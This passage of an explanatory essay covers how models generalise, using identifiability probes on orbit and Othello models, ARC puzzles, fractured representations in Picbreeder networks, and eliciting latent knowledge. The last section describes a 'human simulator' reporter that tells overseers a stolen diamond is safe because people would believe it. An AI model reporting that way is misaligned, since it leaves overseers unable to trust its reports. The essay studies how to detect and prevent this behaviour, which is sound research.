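Distinguishing state: D-IB = 1 − P(same prediction, given that two inputs are in different states)

Suppose that inputs a and b are in state 1, c and d are in state 2, and four refits give these predictions:

| Refit | Label of state 1 | Label of state 2 | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
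| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The pairs in the same state are a–b and c–d. Over four refits they give eight comparisons, and all match except c–d in refit 2 and a–b in refit 4, so R-IB is 6/8, or 0.75. The other four pairs are in different states and give 16 comparisons. Of these, 0, 2, 4 and 2 match in the four refits, a total of 8, so D-IB is 1 − 8/16, or 0.5.

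A perfect learner would score 1 for R-IB but only 0.5 for D-IB, because the two states have the same label in half of the refits. A model that always predicts 1 would score 1 for R-IB and 0 for D-IB, and one that guesses at random would score about 0.5 for each. Both scores are therefore needed. Vafa and colleagues rescale their published scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

The scores depend only on which inputs share a state, so renaming the states doesn't change them. We could use the probe to test whether a network that sorts stones groups them by colour or by grue and bleen. After each refit on stones from before the date, we would check whether a green stone marked as first observed after the date gets the same prediction as the early green stones or the early blue ones.

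#### Orbits without gravity

For their main example, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It learned to predict the planets' next positions from earlier ones, recorded at regular intervals. On new systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

Kepler could also predict orbits, using ellipses, but Newton's theory explained them with a force that applies to many other problems. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether the model's knowledge was more like Kepler's or Newton's. Here a state consists of masses, relative positions and relative velocities, so they used a more general version of the probe that compares numerical predictions. Across 100 refits, the model often made similar predictions for systems in very different states and different predictions for systems in similar states.

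Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the model to predict the force between a planet and its sun. By Newton's law, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. They then summarised the model's predictions using symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. They got a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on the distance. When they ran the same search on the predictions of a nearest-neighbour method that was given the true states, it recovered Newton's law in all five samples.

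The failure to recover Newton's law is more informative than the strange formulas. If predictions are inaccurate, a search for the best short formula can fit their errors, which will differ between samples. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample, but five formulas from one fine-tuned model don't prove that it contains five laws.

#### Lily pads and board games

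Their results were more mixed in two simpler settings. In the first, something moves left, moves right or stays still on a line of positions. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* compares this to a frog that calls out each move as it jumps between lily pads. A network should be able to work out from the calls alone which pad the frog is on. The second was the board game Othello, where the state is the position of all the pieces.

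The networks learned to predict the next move, and nearly all their predicted moves were legal. The table shows rescaled probe scores for two types of network, a transformer and an older design called an LSTM. The "untrained" networks learned the probe's small tasks from random starting weights.

| Network | R-IB, five pads | D-IB, five pads | R-IB, Othello | D-IB, Othello |
|---|---|---|---|---|
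| Transformer, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, pretrained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, untrained | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, pretrained | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

The scores were high with only two pads but fell as the number of pads rose. In Othello, pretraining barely changed the transformer's R-IB but lowered its D-IB, so it became more likely to treat different boards alike.

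Vafa and colleagues found a partial explanation. The pretrained networks tended to group together different boards that allow the same next moves, which makes sense because their only task was to predict the next move. For the transformer, D-IB was 0.46 for pairs of boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for other pairs. When they trained a network to reproduce the whole board, it often got some pieces wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves.

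#### Objections and follow-ups

Pretraining can teach a network something useful about the board even when its probe scores are low. Vafa and colleagues also trained their networks to judge which colour had more pieces. The pretrained transformer was right 95.6% of the time, against 75.4% for one trained from scratch. Judging by the Othello probe scores alone, one would not expect so large a benefit. Across the different types of network, better probe scores tended to go with better results on new tasks, but the correlation ranged from 0.46 to 0.97.

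The scores also depend on the amount of fine-tuning data. For the pretrained transformer on Othello, raising the number of examples from 10 to 500 lowered R-IB from 0.86 to 0.58 and raised D-IB from 0.36 to 0.85. Each pair of scores therefore describes a model together with how it was fine-tuned. This fits Vafa and colleagues' definition of a foundation model as a learning algorithm, but it makes scores from different experiments hard to compare.

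The force test may also look unfair, because a planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit round a much heavier sun, so the model could hardly have worked out the mass from the positions. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two force values from each test system in the fine-tuning data. In principle, the model could use these to allow for the masses and would then only have to learn how the force changes with distance. They also tried pairs of bodies with more similar masses, and the results were still poor.

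The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* objects to calling these networks foundation models, a term for large models trained on huge amounts of data that have many uses. Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three general language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). They gave each model a planet's positions at 450 times, with the force values for 10 of them, and asked it to predict the rest. Most of the predictions were poor, but the prompt did not mention that the numbers were forces, so the models had to identify the quantity as well as calculate it. The test is therefore weak evidence about whether they could apply Newton's law when asked to.

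*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026), the most substantial follow-up, attributes the model's failure to how Vafa and colleagues encoded positions and how much history the model could use. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, each with its own token. At the start of training, the tokens for neighbouring intervals were no more related than those for distant ones, so the network had to learn the geometry of space from examples. Liu and colleagues found that it had learned this geometry only roughly, which left it unable to measure distance accurately and therefore to calculate gravity. The best linear reconstruction of the coordinates from the model's embeddings had an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit appeared as four blurred clouds of points.

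In a simpler task with one coordinate, they found that the error in the learned map followed the approximate formula

1 − R² = 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15,

where V is the number of intervals and D is the number of training tokens. Doubling the number of intervals therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data for a map of the same quality.

Liu and colleagues then gave the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise to the training inputs, so that it learned to tolerate small errors in its own earlier predictions. With a long history of positions, the new model predicted orbits by fitting ellipses, as Kepler did. When they restricted it to the most recent positions, it developed internal representations of Newtonian force. Over short intervals, Newton's laws determine a planet's next position from its last two, so a model that uses forces needs only a short history, while an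 ellipse is hard to fit to so few positions.

This supports Vafa and colleagues' finding about their own model but undermines the general conclusion that transformers can't learn mechanics from orbits. The encoding and the length of the history determined which of two successful generalisations the network learned, much as using "green" or "grue" as an input determined how the stone-sorting network treated late stones. Liu and colleagues also made the problem easier by using orbit data with a single planet and a sun of fixed mass. Finding forces inside a network is also a different test from refitting it to new tasks, so a model could pass one and fail the other.

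The probe is also limited because someone has to propose the states it tests. It can show that a model does not group inputs by Newtonian state or Othello board, but not what grouping the model uses instead. Vafa and colleagues found the grouping by legal moves only because they thought of testing for it.

### Abstract puzzles and stated rules

Some tests are designed around a particular vocabulary of concepts. The best known is ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Chollet based the puzzles on concepts that people are thought to acquire very early, such as objects, counting, symmetry, and inside and outside, and the right answer is the one given by a simple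 rule in that vocabulary.

A solver without this vocabulary could reasonably choose a different rule. Language models often receive the grids as text, with a digit for each colour. Suppose blue is 1, red is 2, green is 3 and yellow is 4. One example starts with a large blue square and a small green square, and only the blue square remains. Another starts with a large red square and a small yellow square, and only the red square remains. A person would probably say "keep the larger square", but "keep the colour with the lower number" also fits and is just as short for a model that reads digits.

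If the new grid has a large blue square and a small red one, both rules keep the blue square, so the model gets the puzzle right whichever rule it used. A grid with a large green square and a small blue one would distinguish the two rules, but a benchmark designer can't anticipate every rival rule for every puzzle.

#### Interactive puzzles

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation introduced in March 2026, replaces the grid pairs with small interactive games. Players get no instructions and have to work out what their actions do and what counts as winning.

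A good score on the games is weaker evidence than a good score on the original puzzles about which rule a model initially prefers. A player who starts with a wrong idea can try it, see it fail and choose another, whereas the puzzles require the solver to extrapolate from a fixed set of examples.

#### Asking for the rule

A model can give the right answer without using the intended rule, so some researchers also ask it to state the rule in words. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) did this in *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?*, using ConceptARC, a set of simpler puzzles each built around one concept. They judged the answers and the stated rules separately.

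When the models received the grids as text, the best ones matched people's accuracy, but their stated rules captured the intended concept less often than people's did and often relied on superficial patterns that happened to fit. With images, the models' accuracy fell sharply, yet many of their stated rules were still correct. In those cases, the models had found the concept but could not apply it correctly to the grid. Accuracy alone would therefore overestimate the models' grasp of the concepts with text and underestimate it with images. The models tested are more than a year old, so the results may not hold for newer ones.

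A stated rule can also mislead, because a model may produce a sensible explanation that played no part in its answer. For example, it may choose by the digits but describe the larger square because people usually do. We can check this with another separating case. If the stated rule is "keep the larger square", we give the model a grid with a large green square and a small blue one. If it keeps the blue square, the stated rule does not describe what it does.

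## When a model's internal features split or mix concepts

Two networks can pass all the same tests and still compute their answers from very different internal features. Those features affect what each network does with untested inputs. Even networks that agree on every possible input can diverge after further training, because training changes the weights that produce the features.

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Kumar, Clune and colleagues argue that ordinary training tends to produce features that serve a network badly in both situations, which they call the fractured entangled representation hypothesis. A representation is fractured if it holds one concept in disconnected pieces, each used in different contexts. For example, a network might count bricks with one mechanism and apples with another. A representation is entangled if concepts that should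 be independent change together, so that changing the hair colour in a generated picture, for instance, also alters the trees in the background. The ideal is a unified factored representation, which holds each concept once and keeps independent concepts apart.

### How a split rule goes wrong

Suppose a network adds 20% sales tax to the price of an order. One version multiplies every price by a single weight, w = 1.20. Another multiplies prices below 100 by a weight a and all other prices by a weight b, where a = b = 1.20. The two versions give the same total for every order.

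The tax then rises to 25%, and the owner fine-tunes both versions on new receipts, all for orders below 100. Gradient descent raises w and a to 1.25 but leaves b at 1.20, because b doesn't affect the totals for these orders.

| Price | Correct new total | Version with one weight | Version with two weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 200 | 250 | 250 | 240 |

Both versions fit all the new receipts, and no further test on small orders would reveal the mistake.

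Entanglement causes a different error. Suppose the second version also calculates the delivery charge for small orders as 10a − 7. When the update raises a from 1.20 to 1.25, the calculated charge rises from 5 to 5.50, although the actual price of delivery hasn't changed. If the new receipts don't show delivery charges, training won't correct this error.

A split rule can also be less accurate before any update, because each piece learns from only some of the data. Suppose the original training set had 990 small orders and 10 large ones, and that errors in the receipts typically shift the apparent tax rate by 2 percentage points. Averaging all 1,000 receipts gives the rate to within about 0.06 points, but a piece that learns only from the 10 large orders gets it to within about 0.6. Kumar and colleagues expect fracture to be most harmful where data are scarce.

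However, if the government had raised the tax only on small orders, the two-weight version would have been right about the order of 200 and the other version wrong. The new receipts fit both policies. Calling the two-weight version fractured therefore assumes that tax on small orders and tax on large orders are one concept, which is a choice of vocabulary.

Training on outputs alone doesn't determine a network's internal features, because different internal mechanisms can match on everything observed. Thomas (2025) makes this point in a theoretical paper, *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II*, and also argues that such training systematically produces fractured, entangled features. But the existence of many matching mechanisms shows only that training permits such features, and whether a network acquires them depends on its inductive bias.

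### Two networks that draw the same skull

The main evidence for the hypothesis comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A user saw 15 pictures, chose one or more as parents, and received a new generation of mutated offspring. Users could publish a picture for others to continue from. They had no set target, so they chose whatever looked interesting, and some ended up with pictures of skulls, butterflies and apples.

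A small network generates each picture. It takes a pixel's horizontal and vertical coordinates, its distance from the centre and a constant, and returns the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. The picture therefore shows the network's output for every input in its domain. Each hidden unit has one value per pixel, so Kumar and colleagues could display every unit as a picture too, using red for low values and blue for high ones.

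They started with the network that had evolved to draw a skull and rearranged it into ordinary layers without changing what it computes. Then they gave the same layered architecture new random weights and trained it by gradient descent to draw the same skull. After 100,000 steps, each using all 65,536 pixels, the trained network's picture was effectively identical to the evolved one's.

In the evolved network, the hidden units showed left–right symmetry from the early layers onward, and different units corresponded to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the hidden units showed an irregular patchwork, much of it fine detail unlike any part of a skull, and the left and right sides matched only in the final output.

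Kumar and colleagues also changed one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the evolved skull network, one weight controlled how far the mouth opened and another made the skull wink. Changing weights in the trained network distorted the skull and almost always broke its symmetry. Changes to the evolved butterfly network kept the wings symmetrical, while changes to the trained one often did not. In the evolved apple network, one weight only swung the stem from side to side. In the trained one, weights that changed the apple's size also changed the stem.

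A network can produce this kind of symmetry if the horizontal coordinate x enters it only through a unit that gives the same value for x and −x, such as a bell-shaped curve centred on zero. Later units then compute the same values on both sides, so changing one of their weights changes both eyes at once. The evolved skull is slightly lopsided, so its network must also use x in some other way, but the two sides share most of the pattern. In the trained network, the two sides match because separate calculations happen to agree, and a change to one need not affect the other.

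### Are the trained features really disordered?

Features can look mixed just because we examine the wrong units. If one unit carries s + t and another carries s − t, neither matches a single concept, but half their sum is s and half their difference is t. To test for this, Kumar and colleagues recombined the trained units into the directions along which their activity varied most. The resulting pictures were slightly more orderly, but still much less orderly than those of the evolved network. Changing random combinations of weights, instead of single weights, gave the same contrast as before, and networks that used only ReLU units were also disorderly. A bad choice of units is therefore an unlikely explanation, though these checks cover only linear recombinations.

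A more serious difficulty is that people judged the order by eye, and people had also bred the evolved networks. Picbreeder's users chose among pictures produced by small random changes to a network, so a network whose changes gave coherent new pictures was more likely to have descendants. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Huizinga, Stanley and Clune, which found that Picbreeder networks had become better at varying in ways people like. Changing a weight to see whether the skull still makes sense is therefore close to the test that the evolved network's ancestors had repeatedly passed, whereas gradient descent training did not reward networks for passing it.

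People may also misjudge what a feature is good for. Image classifiers can predict well from patterns that people don't notice, so a feature that looks like noise to us may still be useful. Sheppard and colleagues, who support the hypothesis, accept that researchers can't yet reliably tell a jumbled representation from one that is unfamiliar but good.

### History or wiring?

Kumar and colleagues think the main cause is the order in which a network acquires its features. Among the skull's ancestors, symmetry appeared between iterations 20 and 36, and a face appeared well before a skull, so later features could build on both. Gradient descent instead trained a network directly on the finished picture. Kumar and colleagues suggest that language models face a similar problem, because they are trained on arithmetic and calculus at the same time. If a model needs arithmetic for calculus before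 its general arithmetic is good enough, it may develop a separate version of arithmetic for calculus.

They also cite a 2011 experiment by Woolley and Stanley, who used Picbreeder's evolutionary algorithm to reproduce particular Picbreeder images, with no people choosing the parents. The resulting networks had more units and connections than the original networks. This suggests that aiming at a fixed target affects the resulting network even without gradient descent, though a larger network isn't necessarily more fractured.

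A rival explanation is the shape of the network. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested this in three ways in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*. First, they kept an evolved network's wiring but retrained its weights from random values. Some of the new features were orderly and many were symmetrical. Second, they trained a densely connected network, then repeatedly removed units that closely resembled another unit in the same layer, retraining after each round. This reduced one network from 5,477 weights to 343 and made its features clearer and more symmetrical. Other methods of cutting the network to the same size did not improve the features in this way. Third, they varied the number of layers and found that, for each picture, the features were most orderly at an intermediate depth.

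The first result is compatible with Kumar and colleagues' explanation, because the network's history produced the wiring. The second is harder to reconcile with it, because ordinary training followed by pruning produced the orderly features. Sheppard and colleagues also obtained more orderly butterflies by adding a penalty to gradient descent, though not with every random seed. So at least some of the order doesn't require an evolutionary history, though that history could still explain why the original networks have so much more of it.

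A high score on the measure used by Do and colleagues can mean that the weights do little, rather than that they control meaningful features. They changed each non-zero weight slightly and asked a vision-language model whether the picture still showed, for example, a skull. The score was the fraction of weights for which the answer was yes. Three standard pruning methods scored 0 on the skull, butterfly and apple, while Do and colleagues' own method always scored above 0. But the answer would also be yes for a weight that hardly affects the picture.

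Their theoretical explanation is also doubtful. They argue that nearly all the solutions gradient descent could find at the best width and depth are orderly, but by their own formula the orderly share is at most 4.7% for a task with two parts and 5 × 10^−19 for one with ten.

*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) describes a new version of Picbreeder in which AI agents choose the parent pictures. The project aimed to recreate the conditions of the original site, not the quality of its networks' features. Examining the new networks' features would help show how much that quality depends on having people choose the parents.

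### From one picture to a language model

Kumar and colleagues compare the whole picture, rather than one pixel, to everything a language model can do. The comparison helps show that correct outputs don't guarantee orderly features, but it leaves out an important difference in the pressure to reuse mechanisms. A network that draws one skull can memorise the two sides separately without losing accuracy, whereas a language model is under more pressure to reuse mechanisms because it has to do a vast number of tasks with the same weights. Kumar and colleagues ask what would happen if one network had to draw two skulls, or eight, or trillions, and leave this to future experiments.

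The skull comparison doesn't test extrapolation either, because both networks already reproduce every pixel correctly. A more direct test, like the tax example, would be to alter the skull's left eye, retrain both networks on only the left half of the picture, and compare the right eyes they produce.

Ordinary training can keep concepts separate, at least in small networks. *Factorization Regret mediates compositional generalization in latent space* (2026) compares two ways of training recurrent networks, which process observations one after another. The network kept the underlying variables separate when training adjusted all the weights, but mixed them by the final observation when training adjusted only the connections into and out of the network.

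#### Evidence that large models split concepts

Some of the evidence is behavioural. Kumar and colleagues told GPT-3 that they had 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, and asked how many things that made. It answered 9 in all three trials. With 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 each time. GPT-4 answered correctly whatever the objects were.

In April 2025, GPT-4o could replace the first, third, fifth and seventh numbers in a list, but it failed all three times it was asked to do the same with the words of a sentence. The two tasks aren't well matched. Replacing "I" with "you" in "I am coming" makes the next word ungrammatical, and GPT-4o changed that word too. Kumar and colleagues take this as a sign that grammar and instruction-following are entangled. A list of unrelated words would have been a better comparison.

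Sheppard and colleagues cite a newer result by Dong and others (2026), in which GPT-5 followed instructions 18.3% less well after rewording that preserved the prompt's meaning. This shows that the model is sensitive to wording, but not that it has separate mechanisms for different wordings.

Studies of what happens inside models give more direct evidence. Nikankin and others (2024), cited by Kumar and colleagues, found that language models often do arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb, some of which apply only within a certain range of numbers. Researchers at Anthropic found that Claude adds 36 and 59 partly by estimating the sum from the rough sizes of the two numbers. A small model trained on Othello moves learned rules as narrow as "if A4 was just played and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 now belong to the opponent". The inconsistent force laws that Vafa and colleagues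 recovered from their orbital model may be another example.

Narrow rules can be useful, because several methods running together can be more reliable than one. People also combine methods, as when they estimate a sum before working it out. Narrow rules are harmful when several of them do the same job in different places and each has to be corrected separately.

#### Evidence that large models share mechanisms

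Researchers at Anthropic, Goodfire and elsewhere have found that language models represent counts, days of the week and colours as points along regular curves or surfaces in their internal activity. Sheppard and colleagues accept this as evidence that the models represent these topics well. The regularity suggests that a model treats the members of each group systematically, though a regular shape alone doesn't prove that the model uses the same mechanism in every context.

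The "toxic persona" feature that OpenAI found in GPT-4o is better evidence of sharing, because strengthening or weakening it changed how often the model gave misaligned answers. But the sharing seems only partial, since training on insecure code and training on bad medical advice changed a model's activity in different directions.

Whether such sharing is good depends on what the developer wanted. The model fine-tuned on old bird names also began to treat the telegraph as a recent invention. This is entanglement if "old bird names" and "the present date" are separate concepts, but if the examples are about how a 19th-century person speaks, the model has changed a single concept consistently.

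Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the units in one type of layer describe a language model's calculations as sparsely as the features of a sparse autoencoder. This challenges the common view that individual units are too mixed to be useful for explaining a model. The result is evidence against extreme mixing but not against fracture, because a model could use few units in each context but different ones every time.

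Sheppard and colleagues suggest that models may have unified representations of topics with plenty of training data and fractured representations of topics with little. This would fit GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3 in counting and the finding that grokking takes exponentially longer as the training set shrinks. But Kumar and colleagues point out that GPT-4 could have improved just by covering more cases separately. If wrong answers count as evidence of fracture and right answers don't count against it, no behavioural test of a fixed model can refute the hypothesis. Testing it requires changing part of the model and seeing what else changes.

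The evidence so far supports a modest version of the hypothesis. Ordinary training can produce fractured and entangled features, and large models seem to split some concepts while sharing others. The evidence doesn't show that most of a large model's features are fractured, or that fracture causes most of its failures.

### How to check a model

The available checks differ mainly in how much access to the model they need.

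| Sign of a problem | How to check | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same operation works on some content and fails on other content | Compare prompts that differ only in content | Low, since it needs only the model's answers | Misses a split if every piece works |
| A correction in one context doesn't carry over to another | Fine-tune a copy in one context and test it in the other | Moderate, with at least one short training run per concept | Too little training can look like a split |
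| A correction changes unrelated answers | Give the original and the fine-tuned copy a broad set of questions | Low once the copy exists | Someone must decide what is unrelated |
| Two contexts depend on different parts of the model | Disable the parts used in one context and test the other | High, since it needs internal access and work to find the parts | Other parts may take over |
| Small weight changes destroy regularities in the output | Change weights and rerun the model | Low for a few hundred weights, but a large model allows only a sample | Needs a reliable judge of the outputs |
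| Units respond in irregular patterns | Draw each unit's response to every input | Low for a small set of possible inputs, impossible for ordinary language | Relies on the human eye |

Fine-tuning a copy is usually the most useful check, because it reproduces the situation in which a split rule does harm. To interpret the result, we also need to train a second copy directly on the other context, which shows how much improvement was possible there. Suppose a correction to a model's medical answers raises its accuracy on related legal questions from 20% to 30%, and direct training on the legal questions raises it from 20% to 90%. The correction then produced 10 of the possible 70 points of improvement, or about 14%.

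A low figure is a problem only if the same rule should hold in both contexts. If the developer knows it should, the easiest fix is to train on examples from both. In the tax example, a few receipts for large orders would have corrected the second weight, even if nobody knew it existed.

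## When the model's concepts differ from ours: honest answers and predicted human answers

Training on examples from both contexts works only if somebody knows the right answers in both. A developer can train a question-answering model only on questions that people can answer, and must rely on extrapolation for the rest. The model may learn to report what its own picture of the world implies, or to predict what a person would say. These two policies differ only where people are mistaken, which is where a more knowledgeable model would be most useful.

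The AI researcher Paul Christiano set out this problem in 2021. He called honest reporting the intended policy and described predicting human answers as an example of an "instrumental" policy, which gives good answers only because they score well in training.

### The diamond and the camera

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, illustrate the problem with the example of an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor takes a camera feed and a plan of action and forecasts what the camera will show. The developers then fine-tune a reporter, which has access to everything the predictor has calculated, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

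At least two reporters fit the training data. The direct translator finds the predictor's internal variables for the diamond and puts them into human terms. The human simulator works out what a person watching the forecast video would conclude.

| Case | Direct translator | Human simulator | In the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | "Yes" | "Yes" | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | "No" | "No" | Yes |
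| A thief takes it behind a screen that shows a perfect picture of it | "No" | "Yes" | No |

The last row is a separating case, but people can't label it correctly, because anyone who watches the video will answer "yes". Goal misgeneralisation in CoinRun was easier to expose, since the researchers could always see where the coin was. Eliciting latent knowledge means finding a training method that reliably produces the direct translator.

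Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove two results about this in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it gives the value the agent's own model of the world makes most probable. For example, an agent that doesn't know its wind gauge has jammed can honestly report a calm day during a gale.

According to one theorem, if an evaluator's mistakes during training follow a learnable pattern, every agent that earns the highest possible reward under all conditions copies the evaluator, including its mistakes. This follows almost directly from the definitions, because repeating a mistake earns more reward than correcting it. Real training rarely reaches the maximum reward, so the theorem describes a pressure on models more than a certain outcome.

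The other theorem assumes that all the feedback during training is correct. If the evaluator would still make mistakes outside the training data, a method that is indifferent between equally capable agents may produce the simulator. Because the theorem covers only indifferent methods, it does not rule out, just as the no-free-lunch theorem does not, that a method with a suitable inductive bias could avoid the simulator. The outcome therefore depends on how training ranks the two reporters.

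### Which answerer is simpler?

There is a good argument that the translator is simpler. To forecast the video, the predictor has to work out what is happening in the vault, so the translator only has to look up the answer, whereas the simulator needs a description of how people reason about vaults, thieves and cameras.

Suppose, for illustration, that the translation takes 50,000 bits to specify and a model of how people answer questions takes 200,000. Both reporters rely on the same predictor, so its length does not affect which is shorter. But a predictor that already forecasts human behaviour contains most of a model of people. The simulator then needs only enough bits to find that model and connect it to the output, say 5,000.

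| Does the predictor already model people? | Direct translator | Human simulator | Favoured by a simplicity prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 50,000 bits | 200,000 bits | Translator, by 150,000 bits |
| Yes | 50,000 bits | 5,000 bits | Simulator, by 45,000 bits |

The ranking reverses once the existing machinery saves the simulator more than 150,000 of its 200,000 bits. A language model learns to predict human writing in pretraining, so the second row seems closer to its situation. But pretraining could also reduce the number of bits the translator needs, and if that number fell below 5,000, the translator would be favoured again.

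#### Errors in the answers

Mistakes in the training answers can also reverse the ranking. Suppose people get 1% of yes-or-no questions wrong, in a pattern that the simulator reproduces exactly. To fit the same answers, the translator needs a list of exceptions, which takes about 0.08 bits per question. After about 1.9 million questions, the list reaches 150,000 bits and cancels the translator's lead in the first row. Random mistakes don't affect the ranking, because neither reporter can predict them and both need the same list.

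People can be much less accurate than this. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a task on which pretrained models far outperform people. Five annotators gave perfectly consistent labels, but only 60% of their test-set labels were correct. A model that learned to predict such labels would lose much of its advantage.

#### Costly translation

Even if the predictor contains no model of people and the training answers contain no mistakes, the translator can still rank below the simulator when the predictor's concepts are very different from ours. *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* compares the two reporters in this case. The translator needs a map from the predictor's states to human ones, which might have to group moving particles into objects or convert an unfamiliar classification of plants into ours. The simulator can avoid this map by working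 from the video, which requires only the human view of which events are likely and what each would look like on camera.

People may have arrived at their view of the world by looking for simple theories that fit what they saw, in which case a simplicity prior would favour that view. There is no similar reason to expect the map between the model's concepts and ours to be short. The post describes this argument as plausible but shaky. Shared natural latents would guarantee that a map exists for those variables, but not that it is short.

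Even a correct translation loses information. If people had no concept of bacteria, an honest report that Alice is ill would leave out the cause, and her illness would look like bad luck. *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* tentatively concludes that this loss is tolerable, because events we can't understand matter to us only through consequences we can understand.

### Attempts to penalise the simulator

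Better training data can make the simulator's task harder. For example, one person could plan a theft and label the video, while the simulator predicts what other observers would say. If the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of, the planner knows which one the thief used, but an observer may never consider it. Christiano and colleagues reply that the reporter could simulate an ideal observer who checks all hundred. That reporter would get every training label right and still miss an attack based on physics that no person knows.

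They therefore looked for penalties that would favour the translator even when both reporters fit the data. For each proposal, they tried to describe a possible predictor for which it would fail. The table includes two ideas from a later competition, described in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*.

| What the penalty targets | Why it should count against the simulator | Counterexample |
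|---|---|---|
| Complexity | The simulator has to describe human reasoning | A more detailed predictor makes translation longer, but human reasoning stays the same length |
| Computation time | The simulator repeats human inference, while the translator reuses the predictor's results | Translation may have to read a vast number of variables, while the human inference may be easy |
| Use of late steps in the predictor's calculation | The simulator needs the finished video | It may be clear that people will be fooled before it is clear what will happen |
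| Usefulness for predicting people | The simulator contains a model of people | A scrambled simulator gives the same answers but is useless for anything else |
| Abrupt changes of answer | The simulator changes its answer as soon as tampering becomes invisible | A tiny change in the predictor's internal state may represent a large change in the world |

The penalty on late steps fails when a thief first makes the camera show a safe diamond whatever happens, then waits for a chance to steal it. While the thief waits, the predictor has already computed what people will believe but not whether the theft will succeed. A reporter under pressure to answer early can save time by saying "yes" as soon as either the diamond is certain to be safe or people are certain to think so.

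The scrambled simulator shows why dependence on human-specific features is hard to penalise. With the illustrative figures, scrambling might add 1,000 bits to the simulator's 5,000, leaving it far shorter than the 50,000-bit translator. An auxiliary model that tried to use the reporter to predict people would get nothing useful from it.

Another proposal is to hide information about people from the model, so that it has no machinery for predicting human answers to reuse. *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* objects that the training answers themselves reveal how people see the world, so hiding other information can't prevent the problem of difficult translation between the model's concepts and ours. It also compares the approach to "security through obscurity", because the approach depends on keeping facts from an increasingly sophisticated system.

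Christiano also suggested a way to offset the bits needed for translation. Training would specify the translation first, then fill in the model of people, keeping only versions that agree with the translator on the training questions. Since this rules out most possible models of people, specifying one of the rest takes fewer bits. With the figures above, the saving could offset at most the 50,000 bits of translation, in which case the two reporters would need the same number of bits. *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, which grew out of work with Christiano, identifies many problems with the proposal and fixes only some of them.

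Christiano and colleagues thought penalising computation time was more promising, especially if training also checked whether answers about similar cases were consistent. A simulator would report many clumsy thefts but no well-hidden ones, a pattern that people might notice even if each answer looked reasonable. A reporter could learn to pass these checks without translating honestly, but that might take more computation than honest translation.

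#### What the counterexamples leave open

The competition drew 197 proposals, of which 32 won prizes for defeating every counterexample published by then. The judges had a new counterexample for each of the main types of winning proposal. These counterexamples show that a penalty can fail for some conceivable predictor, but not how often it would fail for real ones. In 2021 Christiano estimated a chance of about 50% that a solution exists for even the worst case.

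The Alignment Research Center later shifted from translation to detecting anomalies. Its *Finding gliders in the game of life* illustrates anomaly detection with a grid of cells that turn on and off by fixed rules. One sensor often fires exactly 100 steps after another because a small pattern called a glider has travelled between them. Given a new pair of signals, the method searches for an explanation that covers nearly all the training cases but not the new one. If it finds one, it flags the new case as possibly having a different cause.

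In the vault, the camera normally shows a diamond because there is one. If a screen produced the same picture, the cause would be different, so the method should flag it without anyone having to translate the predictor's concepts. But it may also flag harmless cases, such as a glider with an unusual origin. The Center accepts that an anomaly detector alone would not solve the original problem.

### Probing models that give wrong answers

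Researchers have also tried to read what a model knows directly from its internal activity, using probes. A probe is a small classifier that takes this activity as input and predicts something, such as whether a statement is true.

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, ran an early test of whether probes work when the model's answers are wrong. They fine-tuned 96 models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when "Bob" did. For example, when checking addition problems with "Bob" in the prompt, the models were trained to accept a total only if its first digit was one too high. The researchers trained probes on easy Alice questions and tested them on hard Bob questions.

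They scored each probe by its AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen false one. Random guessing scores 0.5. The best type of probe averaged 0.79. A probe trained on Bob's answers scored 0.53, and one trained on correct answers to Alice's questions scored 0.87, so the best type recovered about three quarters of the gap between those two scores. When the test questions were no harder than the training questions, it recovered 89% of the gap.

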